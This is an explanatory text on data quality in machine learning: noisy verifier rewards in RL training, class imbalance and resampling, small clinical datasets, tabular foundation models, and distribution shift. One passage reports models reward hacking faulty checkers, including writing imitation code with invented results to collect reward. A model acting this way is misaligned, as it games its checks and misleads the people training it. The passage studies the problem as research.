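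In 2026, researchers disagreed about the same question in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training language models. The model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, and a program checks each one against an answer key or a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A wrong reward acts like a wrong label, and it can come from a faulty checker or a faulty key.

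Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether wrong verdicts change where training ends up or only how fast it gets there. The average reward for an answer follows the same equation as before, with a as the checker's false-positive rate and b as its false-negative rate. Training compares answers to the same problem, so the rewards don't have to be accurate as long as correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. This happens whenever the checker's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate. The correction formula divides by the difference between these two rates, J = 1 − a − b.

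In their mathematical model, if J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0 the trained model makes no progress, and below zero it loses what it knew. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 13 percent of new problems at the first attempt. Training without flipped verdicts raised this to 20.8 percent, and training at J = 0.7 raised it to 18.6 percent. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0 percent when the only errors were correct programs being rejected, and 14.6 percent when the only errors were wrong programs being accepted. At J = 0 the model barely improved, and at J = −0.1 it ended up solving almost nothing.

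Learning reversed about where the theory predicted. The evidence that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training is weaker, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have finished.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems and random flips. In their main experiment, each problem had a set probability of having all the verdicts on the model's answers reversed. Average scores stayed within one point of clean training up to 20 percent noise and within about two points at 30 percent, then dropped substantially from 40 percent. The uncertainty was wider than those margins, and at 20 percent noise the true effect could have been a loss of nearly three points. Flipping verdicts individually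 seemed to do more damage at the same noise rate, but this comparison had only a couple of runs per setting. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so their experiments don't cover a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of mistake in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a maths model on answer keys made of wrong answers that the model had given. An earlier team had built this dataset and reported surprisingly little harm from it. Zhu and Kang rechecked it and found that about 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Removing those left 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. The model trained on them finished 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct keys, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.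 Slow learning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after the three passes they used.

Zhu and Kang then made half the keys wrong and tried five improved training algorithms. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on the same noisy data. One of the five was a correction based on error rates, and they gave it the true rates.

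A correction with the true rates can fail because a rate is an average over problems, and these errors aren't spread evenly over answers. Where the key is wrong, the checker always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular mistake. J is negative on that problem, so Rad and colleagues' criterion predicts that the model will unlearn the right answer there, even if J is well above zero across the whole dataset. The model also already tended to make these mistakes, so its average reward was 149 percent higher on the wrong keys than on the clean ones.

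The two findings are therefore compatible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reconciles them in the same way, by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The survey also suggests that random flips can do more than slow learning. In one of the studies, a model from the Llama family collapsed when 30 percent of problems had flipped rewards, while a Qwen model lost only about four points at 40 percent. In another, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though the training setup may explain part of that.

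Reinforcement learning has a further problem that ordinary classification lacks, because the model can find and exploit the checker's mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faulty checkers for arithmetic problems. A checker that wrongly rejected a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" left the model stuck below the level of clean training. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training may be a poor predictor of the damage.

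*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that repairs some of the harm from wrong answer keys. If the model would never produce the wrong answer in the key, the problem is wasted because none of the model's attempts earns a reward. If the model sometimes produces that answer, training reinforces it. The method tracks the most common answer among the model's attempts at each problem, and replaces the key with that answer if its share has been growing and it has been the most common for most of training. This can work because skills learned on problems with correct keys carry over to those with wrong keys.

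When half the keys had errors of the wasteful kind, the method raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9, about what ordinary training achieved with a tenth of the keys wrong. With the same share of reinforcing errors, it raised the score from 35.5 to 41.9. With reinforcing errors in 90 percent of the keys, it raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, roughly the model's score before any training.

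This weakens the claim that algorithms can't compensate for wrong keys, but it doesn't refute Zhu and Kang's results. Their five algorithms did not include this one, and their wrong keys stayed fixed, whereas Yang and colleagues chose theirs from the model's current mistakes during training. A majority vote may override a wrong key more easily if the key changes. The theory behind the method also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. If the model's most common answer is the wrong one, a majority vote will presumably confirm it.

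The alternative is to fix the labels. Zhu and Kang did this for 600 problems from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, which contained real errors made by human annotators. One person proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until they agreed or, in two cases, a third person decided. They changed 372 of the 600 answers. Five models trained on the original answers were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. When the models were trained on the original answers using the algorithm that corrects for error rates, they were still 5.1 to 16.3 percent less accurate.

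## When can class imbalance and small size be overcome?

A dataset whose labels are all correct can still be too small or contain too few examples of the class that matters most. The term "class imbalance" covers three different problems, only one of which is a lack of information, though developers often treat imbalance as a fault to repair before training.

### Three problems called imbalance

Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of patients. A program that calls everyone healthy is right 99 percent of the time but never finds a case. The problem here is the accuracy score. A score that measures discrimination, or how well a program ranks ill patients above healthy ones, reveals the failure. But Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping the Balance* that discrimination can mislead too, because a model that ranks well may still raise mostly false alarms. Out of 10,000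 patients, a model that flags 90 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the healthy will flag 90 people with the disease and 990 without it.

A badly chosen decision threshold causes a different problem. Many programs classify a patient as positive only if the predicted probability is above 50 percent. When a disease is rare, even a perfectly calibrated model may never predict a probability that high, so it appears to miss every case. The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is k times as bad as a false alarm, treating a patient with probability p is worthwhile when kp is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/(k + 1). For k = 20, that is about 4.8 percent. The threshold can be changed without new data or retraining.

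A dataset has too little information about rare cases only when they are few in number, whatever their percentage. Andersen and colleagues used a dataset of 3.7 million readings from intensive care, of which 1.85 percent, or about 68,000, show dangerously low blood sugar. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) used a dataset with a similar percentage of rare cases, 1.4 percent, but with only 2,417 rows, so it has 34 of them. A count of n rare cases typically varies by about √n by chance, so a rate based on 34 cases is uncertain by about 17 percent of its value, and one based on 68,000 by about 0.4 percent.

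The second figure is too optimistic, because many of the blood-sugar readings come from the same patients. Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026), in *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, warn that treating several admissions of one patient as independent records makes a dataset look larger than it is. Even so, the intensive care dataset has plenty of rare cases, unlike the smaller one.

### Correcting for a different base rate

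A model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients will overstate the risk wherever the base rate (the share of cases that have the condition) is low. A short formula corrects this.

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with features x is ill are

odds(ill | x) = (P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)) × odds(ill)

The ratio in brackets is how much more common these features are among ill patients than among healthy ones. It does not depend on how many ill patients there are. If the ill look the same in training and in deployment, and so do the healthy, only the last factor changes between the two. Therefore

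odds in deployment = model's odds × (base-rate odds in deployment / base-rate odds in training)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a condition outputs 0.8 for a patient, and the condition affects 1 percent of the patients the model will be used on. The model's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The base-rate odds are 1 in the training data and 1/99 in deployment, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/99 = 4/99. This is a risk of 4/103, or about 3.9 percent.

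Counting patients gives the same answer. Odds of 4 mean that these features are four times as common among the ill as among the healthy, for example 40 percent versus 10 percent. Of 10,000 patients, 40 of the 100 ill and 990 of the 9,900 healthy would have them, so 3.9 percent of the 1,030 patients with these features would be ill. If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this patient falls just below the threshold for treatment, although the raw output was 80 percent.

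The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it does not change their ranking. After balancing, an output of 50 percent corresponds here to a true risk of 1 percent. People who balance the classes and keep the usual 50 percent threshold are therefore acting as if a missed case were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which few of them probably intend.

### What resampling does

Many developers change the training data until the classes are equal in size. Random undersampling discards cases from the common class, and random oversampling copies cases from the rare one. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new rare cases. It picks a rare case, finds its nearest neighbours among the other rare cases (often five), and places a new case at a random point between that case and one of those neighbours. For example, it might use pneumonia patients aged 40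 and 60 to create a 52-year-old patient whose temperature and blood values also lie between theirs.

Anyone who has the original data can resample it, so in Blackwell's terms each resampled dataset is a garbling of the original, and an ideal user gains nothing from it. Resampling could still help a learning algorithm that handles rare classes badly, but this has to be tested by experiment.

Andersen and colleagues tried oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The rarer outcome made up 1.9 to 34.9 percent of cases. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class balance of the training data, and tested every model on data with the original balance. Discrimination fell by a median of 0.002 with oversampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, and undersampling made no clear difference. The Brier score, which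 is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

The base-rate formula predicts that a model trained on equal classes should overstate the odds by the ratio of common to rare cases in the original data. The table shows the factor by which each model overstated the odds on average in four of the tasks, calculated from the calibration intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report.

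| Task and type of model | Expected factor | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 24 | 31 | 26 | 6.1 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 21 | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

In these tasks, undersampling distorted the odds by roughly the factor the formula predicts, so much of the harm can be undone by dividing by that factor. The formula doesn't always hold. In a task about weekly low blood sugar, the factor was below 3 instead of about 9. With boosted trees, SMOTE distorted the odds far less than expected, and in one task so did plain copying. A likely reason is that these models are flexible enough to fit the added cases closely while changing little for new patients who differ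 from those cases.

Liu compared the same methods on five public datasets, with two kinds of tree-based model and ten random seeds. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across ten bands of predictions.

| Training data | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
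| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Liu concluded that SMOTE does little harm and usually improves ranking, while undersampling is dangerous. Undersampling did worst on the dataset with 34 rare cases, where the error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to size, because undersampling left only about 50 rows, and a control model trained on a balanced random subsample of that size did equally badly. But undersampling also produces a balanced subsample of 50 rows, so the control can't separate the effect of small size from that of the changed base rate. The changed base rate could account for most of the increase. If the error of 0.395 consists of overestimates, the average prediction was about 41 percent for an outcome that occurs 1.4 percent of the time, and the formula that corrects for the base rate would turn 41 percent into about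 1 percent.

However, the formula did not correct for SMOTE in Liu's test on boosted trees, where it raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, which breaks the formula's assumption. That is probably part of the reason, but plain copying doesn't change what the rare cases look like, and it also fell short of the expected factor in the intensive care task. A simpler explanation, based on the table of factors, may be that the formula overcorrects. For undiagnosed diabetes, it would divide the odds by 24 when SMOTE had inflated them only about sixfold, making the corrected odds four times too low. The formula might well work after logistic regression, even with SMOTE.

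Liu recommends recalibration, which uses held-out cases to fit a curve that converts the model's outputs into observed frequencies. Recalibration more than halved the error of the original model, but it also removed SMOTE's advantage in ranking, partly because it reserved 30 percent of the training data. Liu didn't recalibrate a model trained on the original data, so it isn't clear that SMOTE contributed anything to the final result. Andersen and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which recalibration did not fully undo the damage from resampling.

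For clinical work, the ten real tasks are better evidence than Liu's five datasets, and they give little reason to resample. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and moving the threshold. They found one exception in the 3.7 million intensive care readings, where undersampling raised discrimination from 0.88 to 0.91, though it also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Undersampling discards common cases, but with 68,000 rare ones this dataset still had plenty left. In a dataset with fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, undersampling left too little data and lowered discrimination from 0.73 to 0.65.

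### Why small training sets mislead

Suppose a clinic has ten patients on a drug and wants to know their risk of a bleed. If the true risk is 8 percent, there is a 43 percent chance that none of the ten has bled, in which case the clinic would estimate the risk as zero. Statisticians use the term "variance" for this dependence on which patients happen to be in the sample. The typical error of an estimate from ten patients is about 9 percentage points.

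Now suppose an earlier study followed 40 similar patients, of whom two bled. If the clinic adds them to its own ten, the typical error falls to about 3 points. The extra patients pull the estimate towards 5 percent, which introduces a bias, but they reduce the variance by much more. The two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the clinic's patients are unusual and their true risk is 30 percent, pooling makes the estimate worse. The pooled estimate will be off by about 20 points, compared with 14 for the clinic's own data. With 1,000 patients of its own, the clinic would get about the right answer with or without pooling.

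When a predictive model is trained on few cases with many features, some features will separate the ill from the healthy by luck, and the model will fit them as if they were real patterns. This is overfitting, and it typically makes predictions too extreme.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured the effect on simulated patients whose true risks were known. One of the methods was penalised logistic regression, which restrains large coefficients. With 200 patients, about 20 of whom had the outcome, its median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 is ideal. In one scenario with about six cases, it was 0.53. At that slope, if one patient's predicted odds are four times another's, their true odds are only about twice as high.

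Simpler models overfit less. Ebrahim also tried a generalised additive model, which can fit a curved effect for each feature. With 200 patients it was the least accurate of the methods, with an average error of 4 to 5 percentage points, against 2 to 4 for the penalised regression. The simpler penalised regression did better even where the true relationship was curved and its own shape was therefore wrong. Choosing a simple model adds information by assuming that the true relationship is close to simple.

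### Borrowing from pretrained models

A richer source of outside information is a model already trained on other data. For spreadsheets of numbers and categories, the best-known line of such models is TabPFN. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random network of causes and effects, with curves, step-like rules, noise and missing values, and trained the model to predict answers they had hidden. A user gives the finished model a whole training table along with the new cases, and it returns predictions in one pass without adjusting its parameters.

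The artificial tables in effect serve the same purpose as the earlier 40 patients. Hollmann and colleagues describe the output as an approximation to Bayesian prediction, with the artificial tables as the prior belief about which patterns are likely. On public datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did as well with half the training rows as the next best method with all of them.

The advantage should shrink as the user's own data grow, and in lending it does. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports how much of the variation in lenders' losses on defaulted loans each model explained. With 130 loans, the third version of TabPFN explained 45 percent, compared with 33 percent for the conventional method CatBoost and 17 percent for linear regression. With 4,600 loans, TabPFN explained 58 percent and CatBoost 55 percent.

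Results on patient data are more mixed. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, says that this version beat XGBoost, a widely used method, on every small or medium classification dataset in its benchmark, but XGBoost ran on its default settings. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026), Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues compared the same version with twelve tuned conventional methods on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN-2.5 beat the best of them on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in discrimination. Shaktah and colleagues suggest that the artificial tables may not capture the noise and variety of clinical records.

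The comparison put TabPFN at somewhat of a disadvantage because it used the highest-scoring of twelve other models on each task. The cohorts also ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so some were far too large for pretraining to help much. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, which used hospital data, reports more favourable results for TabPFN. On one dataset, TabPFN had a Brier score of 0.124, against 0.134 for both logistic regression and CatBoost.

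Ebrahim's simulation suggests that the advantage rarely extends to calibration. Ebrahim tested the version introduced in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which accepts up to a million rows. Its predicted risks were closer to the truth than those of the penalised regression in only one of the 45 main scenarios, which had 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3 percent of them. In the other 44, the two were equivalent by a standard that Ebrahim had fixed in advance.

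### Language models and a thousand examples

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, can work with very few examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training a language model with 32 billion parameters on s1K, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and produced a strong reasoning model. Developers had often assumed that this would take more than 100,000 examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough, and that adding more can make results worse.

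A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that they work where pretraining has already supplied knowledge of the subject, so the examples only need to demonstrate how to use it. The s1K experiment fits this idea, although it also drew on one of Google's Gemini models, which wrote the worked reasoning. The result therefore relied on an enormous amount of data beyond the thousand examples. There is little reason to expect a thousand examples to do the same in a subject that the pretraining data barely covered.

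### How many patients a clinical model needs

Guidance on sample size for clinical models was first based on rules of thumb, and later on formulas for ordinary regression. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that those formulas do not apply directly to methods such as random forests, which may need substantially more data. Many developers do not calculate a sample size at all. According to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, datasets for predictive AI are often too small, and researchers rarely justify their size.

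Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, offer a procedure that works for any method. Researchers write down a reference model, usually based on earlier studies, and treat it as the truth. They also need a real, pilot or artificial dataset with the same mix of features as the target population. A computer then generates thousands of training sets of a given size, trains the planned model on each, and measures how far it falls short of the reference model, which Riley and colleagues call degradation. The researchers raise the size until the degradation is acceptable. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents pmsims, free software that also uses simulation.

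Even if models developed at a given sample size perform acceptably on average, a developer has only one dataset, which may produce a worse model. Riley and colleagues therefore suggest targets such as a 90 percent chance that the calibration slope lies between 0.9 and 1.1, or that discrimination falls short by less than 0.025.

Targets like these can require many patients. Ebrahim counted a model as well calibrated if its slope and intercept were within 0.1 of their ideal values and its average predicted risk was close to the true average. With 3,000 patients, the penalised regression, TabPFN-3.5 and another pretrained model met this standard in 63 to 83 percent of samples when the outcome affected 10 or 30 percent of patients, but in only 35 to 50 percent when it affected 3 percent.

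Much of the failure with the rare outcome comes from sampling error in the base rate. A sample of 3,000 contains about 90 cases, so the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.3 percentage points, which is also the margin that Ebrahim allowed for the average risk. Any method that takes its base rate from the sample will therefore fall outside that margin about a third of the time, however well it handles the features. Using the true rate from a disease registry would remove this part of the error, through the same formula that corrects for balanced classes.

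Local data can serve the same purpose if there are enough of them. On real clinical datasets, Ebrahim found that no model coped with a change in the event rate between populations, and that recalibration on 500 local patients largely repaired the damage. A hundred patients were too few. In one simulated scenario, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on 100 patients raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, because the correction was itself overfitted. (Testing a model on a small sample raises further problems.)

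### Where borrowed knowledge runs out

The sample-size procedure depends on its reference model, as the clinic's estimate depended on the earlier study. If the borrowed part doesn't suit the task, the result can be worse than without it. Even a single setting can cause this. TabICLv2, another pretrained model in Ebrahim's simulation, comes with a setting that makes its predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and an outcome that affected 3 percent of them, its average predicted risk was only about 2.4 percent. When Ebrahim changed the setting in a test where the outcome affected 10 percent of patients, the model's error at that size fell by about half.

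In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for such limits across 142 datasets. Pretrained models did best on small datasets where the test cases were a random sample of the same population. They did worse than tuned conventional methods when there were more than 100,000 training rows, which leave little need for what the model learned in pretraining. They also did worse when the test cases came from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Several members of the team also develop such models, which makes the unfavourable result more credible.

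Prior Labs then trained TabPFN-3.5 on more artificial tables in which the test cases come from a new group. The new version matched the best conventional methods on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows. We would expect this if the earlier tables had been unsuitable to learn from, but Prior Labs also enlarged the model and changed how it processes each cell, so the new tables may not fully explain the improvement.

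Borrowing from other data can't guarantee good results for a group that none of the data includes. Suppose neither the hospital's X-ray archive nor the data behind a pretrained model contains any children. Pneumonia could look one way in children or another without changing a single training record. Any method would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and that model must be wrong about some children in at least one of them. SMOTE can't help, because it only creates cases that fall between those already recorded. The model might still work if children's films resemble adults' closely enough, but nobody could find that out without films of children.

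## What is a mismatch between data and use, and why does more data not remove it?

A mismatch is a systematic difference between the data and the task. The absence of children from the X-ray archive is one example, and adding another 50,000 films of adults would not fix it. More films of the same kind also wouldn't fix mismatches that are harder to notice, where the films show the right patients but come from the wrong machine or year, or have the wrong labels.

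### Where mismatches come from

Suppose other hospitals want to use a model trained on the archive. Their patients may be younger or less ill, which is a mismatch in population. Their machines may produce darker films, which is a mismatch in measurement conditions. They may also use the model years after the archive's last film, when a new virus is spreading.

The target can be wrong too. We want to predict whether the patient had pneumonia, but the archive's software-generated label is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the real target. Finally, the data may not suit the decision the prediction is used for. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics needs to know whether a pneumonia is bacterial, because antibiotics don't work on viruses. Even a model that detected pneumonia perfectly wouldn't provide that information.

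Mismatches in population, measurement and time appear as distribution shift, a statistical difference between the training data and the cases met in use. As before, X stands for the features and Y for the answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but the chance of each answer for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. In label shift, the base rate P(Y) changes, but the distribution of features among the ill stays the same, as does the distribution among the healthy. In concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, so the correct prediction for the same film changes. Each source of mismatch can produce any of these shifts.

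| Source | Inputs change | Base rate changes | Relation of answers to inputs changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients are older | Clinic patients are ill less often than inpatients | A shadow that suggests pneumonia in an adult is a normal thymus gland in a baby |
| Measurement | Films are darker | Doctors X-ray only the worst cases | The new machine leaves a haze that looks like fluid |
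| Time | The town ages | The flu season ends | A new disease causes shadows that used to mean something else |

The changes rarely happen one at a time. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), critics consider pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for many common problems. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain that if an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the answer, and differs between two places, then the inputs, the base rate and the relation between inputs and answer can all change together. One of their examples is predicting from a household's details whether it receives food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so households with identical details can have different answers in different states.

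The target or the decision can be wrong even when the data has not shifted. The model will still predict the software's reading if it is used on the same ward, with the same machine, the day after the last film in the archive was taken. In the formula for risk, the fault lies in the choice of Y or of the loss ℓ, so comparing the films in the archive with those in use can't reveal it.

### What size can and cannot do

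The effect of size is easiest to see in the simplest estimate of all, an average. An agency once asked the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to put more trust in a survey of 5 percent of a population or in administrative records covering 80 percent. In reply, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived this identity:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

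Here N is the population size, n is the number of people recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person.

To derive the identity, let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the answer. The sample average is the population mean of R × G divided by the mean of R. Subtracting the mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by the mean of R. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G. The mean of R is f = n/N and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n). The derivation uses only algebra, so the identity holds for any sample, as long as the recorded answers are true.

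About 231 million people were eligible to vote in the US in 2016. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 2.3 million, tell a survey how they will vote, and exactly half of all eligible voters support Donald Trump. Meng estimated from a large election survey that year that the correlation ρ between responding and supporting Trump was about −0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5/√400, also 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones.

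In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else, a difference that no pollster would notice. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is about 0.06 percentage points, so an analyst who relied on it would be almost certain of a figure that is 2.5 points off.

Suppose that twice as many people respond, 1.9 percent of supporters and 2.1 percent of the rest. The sample still puts Trump at 47.5 percent, so the error is just as large even though the margin of error is smaller. More responses of the same kind begin to help only when the survey reaches a large part of the population, because the people it misses are then too few to change the result much. Even then, they may help only slightly. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible voters would give an estimate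 no more accurate than 400 random answers would.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ, the correlation between whether people are in the sample and the answers they would give, down to about 1/√N, where N is the population size. For the American electorate, that is 0.00007. Without random sampling, nobody can estimate ρ from the sample, because it lacks the answers of the people left out. Meng also holds that data quality is always specific to a particular study, because ρ depends on which answer is being averaged.

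A predictive model in effect estimates many averages, one for each kind of patient, and the identity applies within each kind. Suppose the archive has few patients over 80, but whether they were X-rayed didn't depend on whether they were ill. Then ρ is about zero within that age group, and the only problem is the small number of cases. If doctors X-rayed only the old patients they suspected of having pneumonia, ρ is positive, and the model will overstate the risk for old patients in general, no matter how many X-rays it learns from.

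### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Usually nobody knows the true average, so ρ can't be calculated. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

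| Survey | Typical number of responses | Whom it could reach | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet | 4 points |

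A random sample of nine people would typically be off by about 17 points when the true rate is near one half. Comparing errors in this way, Bradley and colleagues estimated that Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses in April were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's margins of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves, while the Census survey's almost never did. Small surveys can also miss, though, as did two of the three others that the team checked.

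To correct their samples, all the surveys gave extra weight to people in underrepresented age and sex groups. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people without a college degree, who were less often vaccinated, had a share of its sample nearly 20 points below their share of the population. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and sex, to approximate Facebook's scheme. It then overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for Facebook at the time. So most of the difference between these two surveys came from who took part, and their samples differed in traits that the weights didn't cover, perhaps politics or rural residence.

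The Facebook survey's operators at Carnegie Mellon University accepted that it overstated vaccination but disputed the implications. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to a draft of the article, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) explained that they had designed the survey to detect sudden local changes, for which a steady bias does little harm. They also tested how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They argued that no single number can summarise a survey's suitability for every purpose.

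Later work largely supports the claim that the same data can suit one use and not another. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that a week of the same survey was as informative as about 15 random responses for estimating the US vaccination rate, but about 10,000 for estimating the change since the week before. Bradley and colleagues had objected that the survey also overstated the rise, and the later figures show that it did, by roughly 0.7 percentage points a week, or about 10 points over 14 weeks. A health department watching for a sudden jump could tolerate that error, but not one that wanted to know in May how many people were still unprotected. The responses and their bias were the same in both cases, so the difference in usefulness came from what the department wanted to know.

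### The error of a model in a new setting

For models that classify cases, the standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

An ordinary test measures the error in the old setting, and more training data can reduce that error. The term ½d measures how different the inputs are in the two settings. For any two models in the family that the developer is choosing from, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the old setting and the new one. The largest such difference, over all pairs of models, is ½d. Estimating it requires no labels, and a developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, d is small.

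The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors that a single model can have across the two settings. The proof compares the trained model with the model that achieves this sum, the best joint model. In the new setting, the trained model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the old setting, where it can't exceed the sum of the two models' errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

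Suppose that half the X-rays at each of two hospitals come from a portable machine, and that the type of machine is the model's only feature. Hospital A uses the portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. Of these patients, 80 percent have pneumonia, compared with 20 percent of its other patients. Hospital B uses it for routine checks in nursing homes, where 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, and uses the fixed machine for its seriously ill patients, 80 percent of whom have pneumonia. The rule "portable means pneumonia" is therefore wrong for 20 percent of patients at A and 80 percent at B. Only four rules are possible, and the error rates of each at the two hospitals add up to 100 percent, so λ is 1. Both hospitals have the same mix of inputs, so d is zero and does not reveal the problem. A model trained on a million more X-rays from hospital A would still learn the same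 rule, because that rule has the lowest error there.

It helps to record how ill each patient is. The rule "seriously ill means pneumonia" is wrong for 20 percent of patients at each hospital, which lowers λ to 0.4. For models that use only this feature, the bound on the error at B is 20 + 0 + 40 = 60 percent, although the actual error is 20 percent. The bound is often loose, so it is more useful for showing what could go wrong than for forecasting the error.

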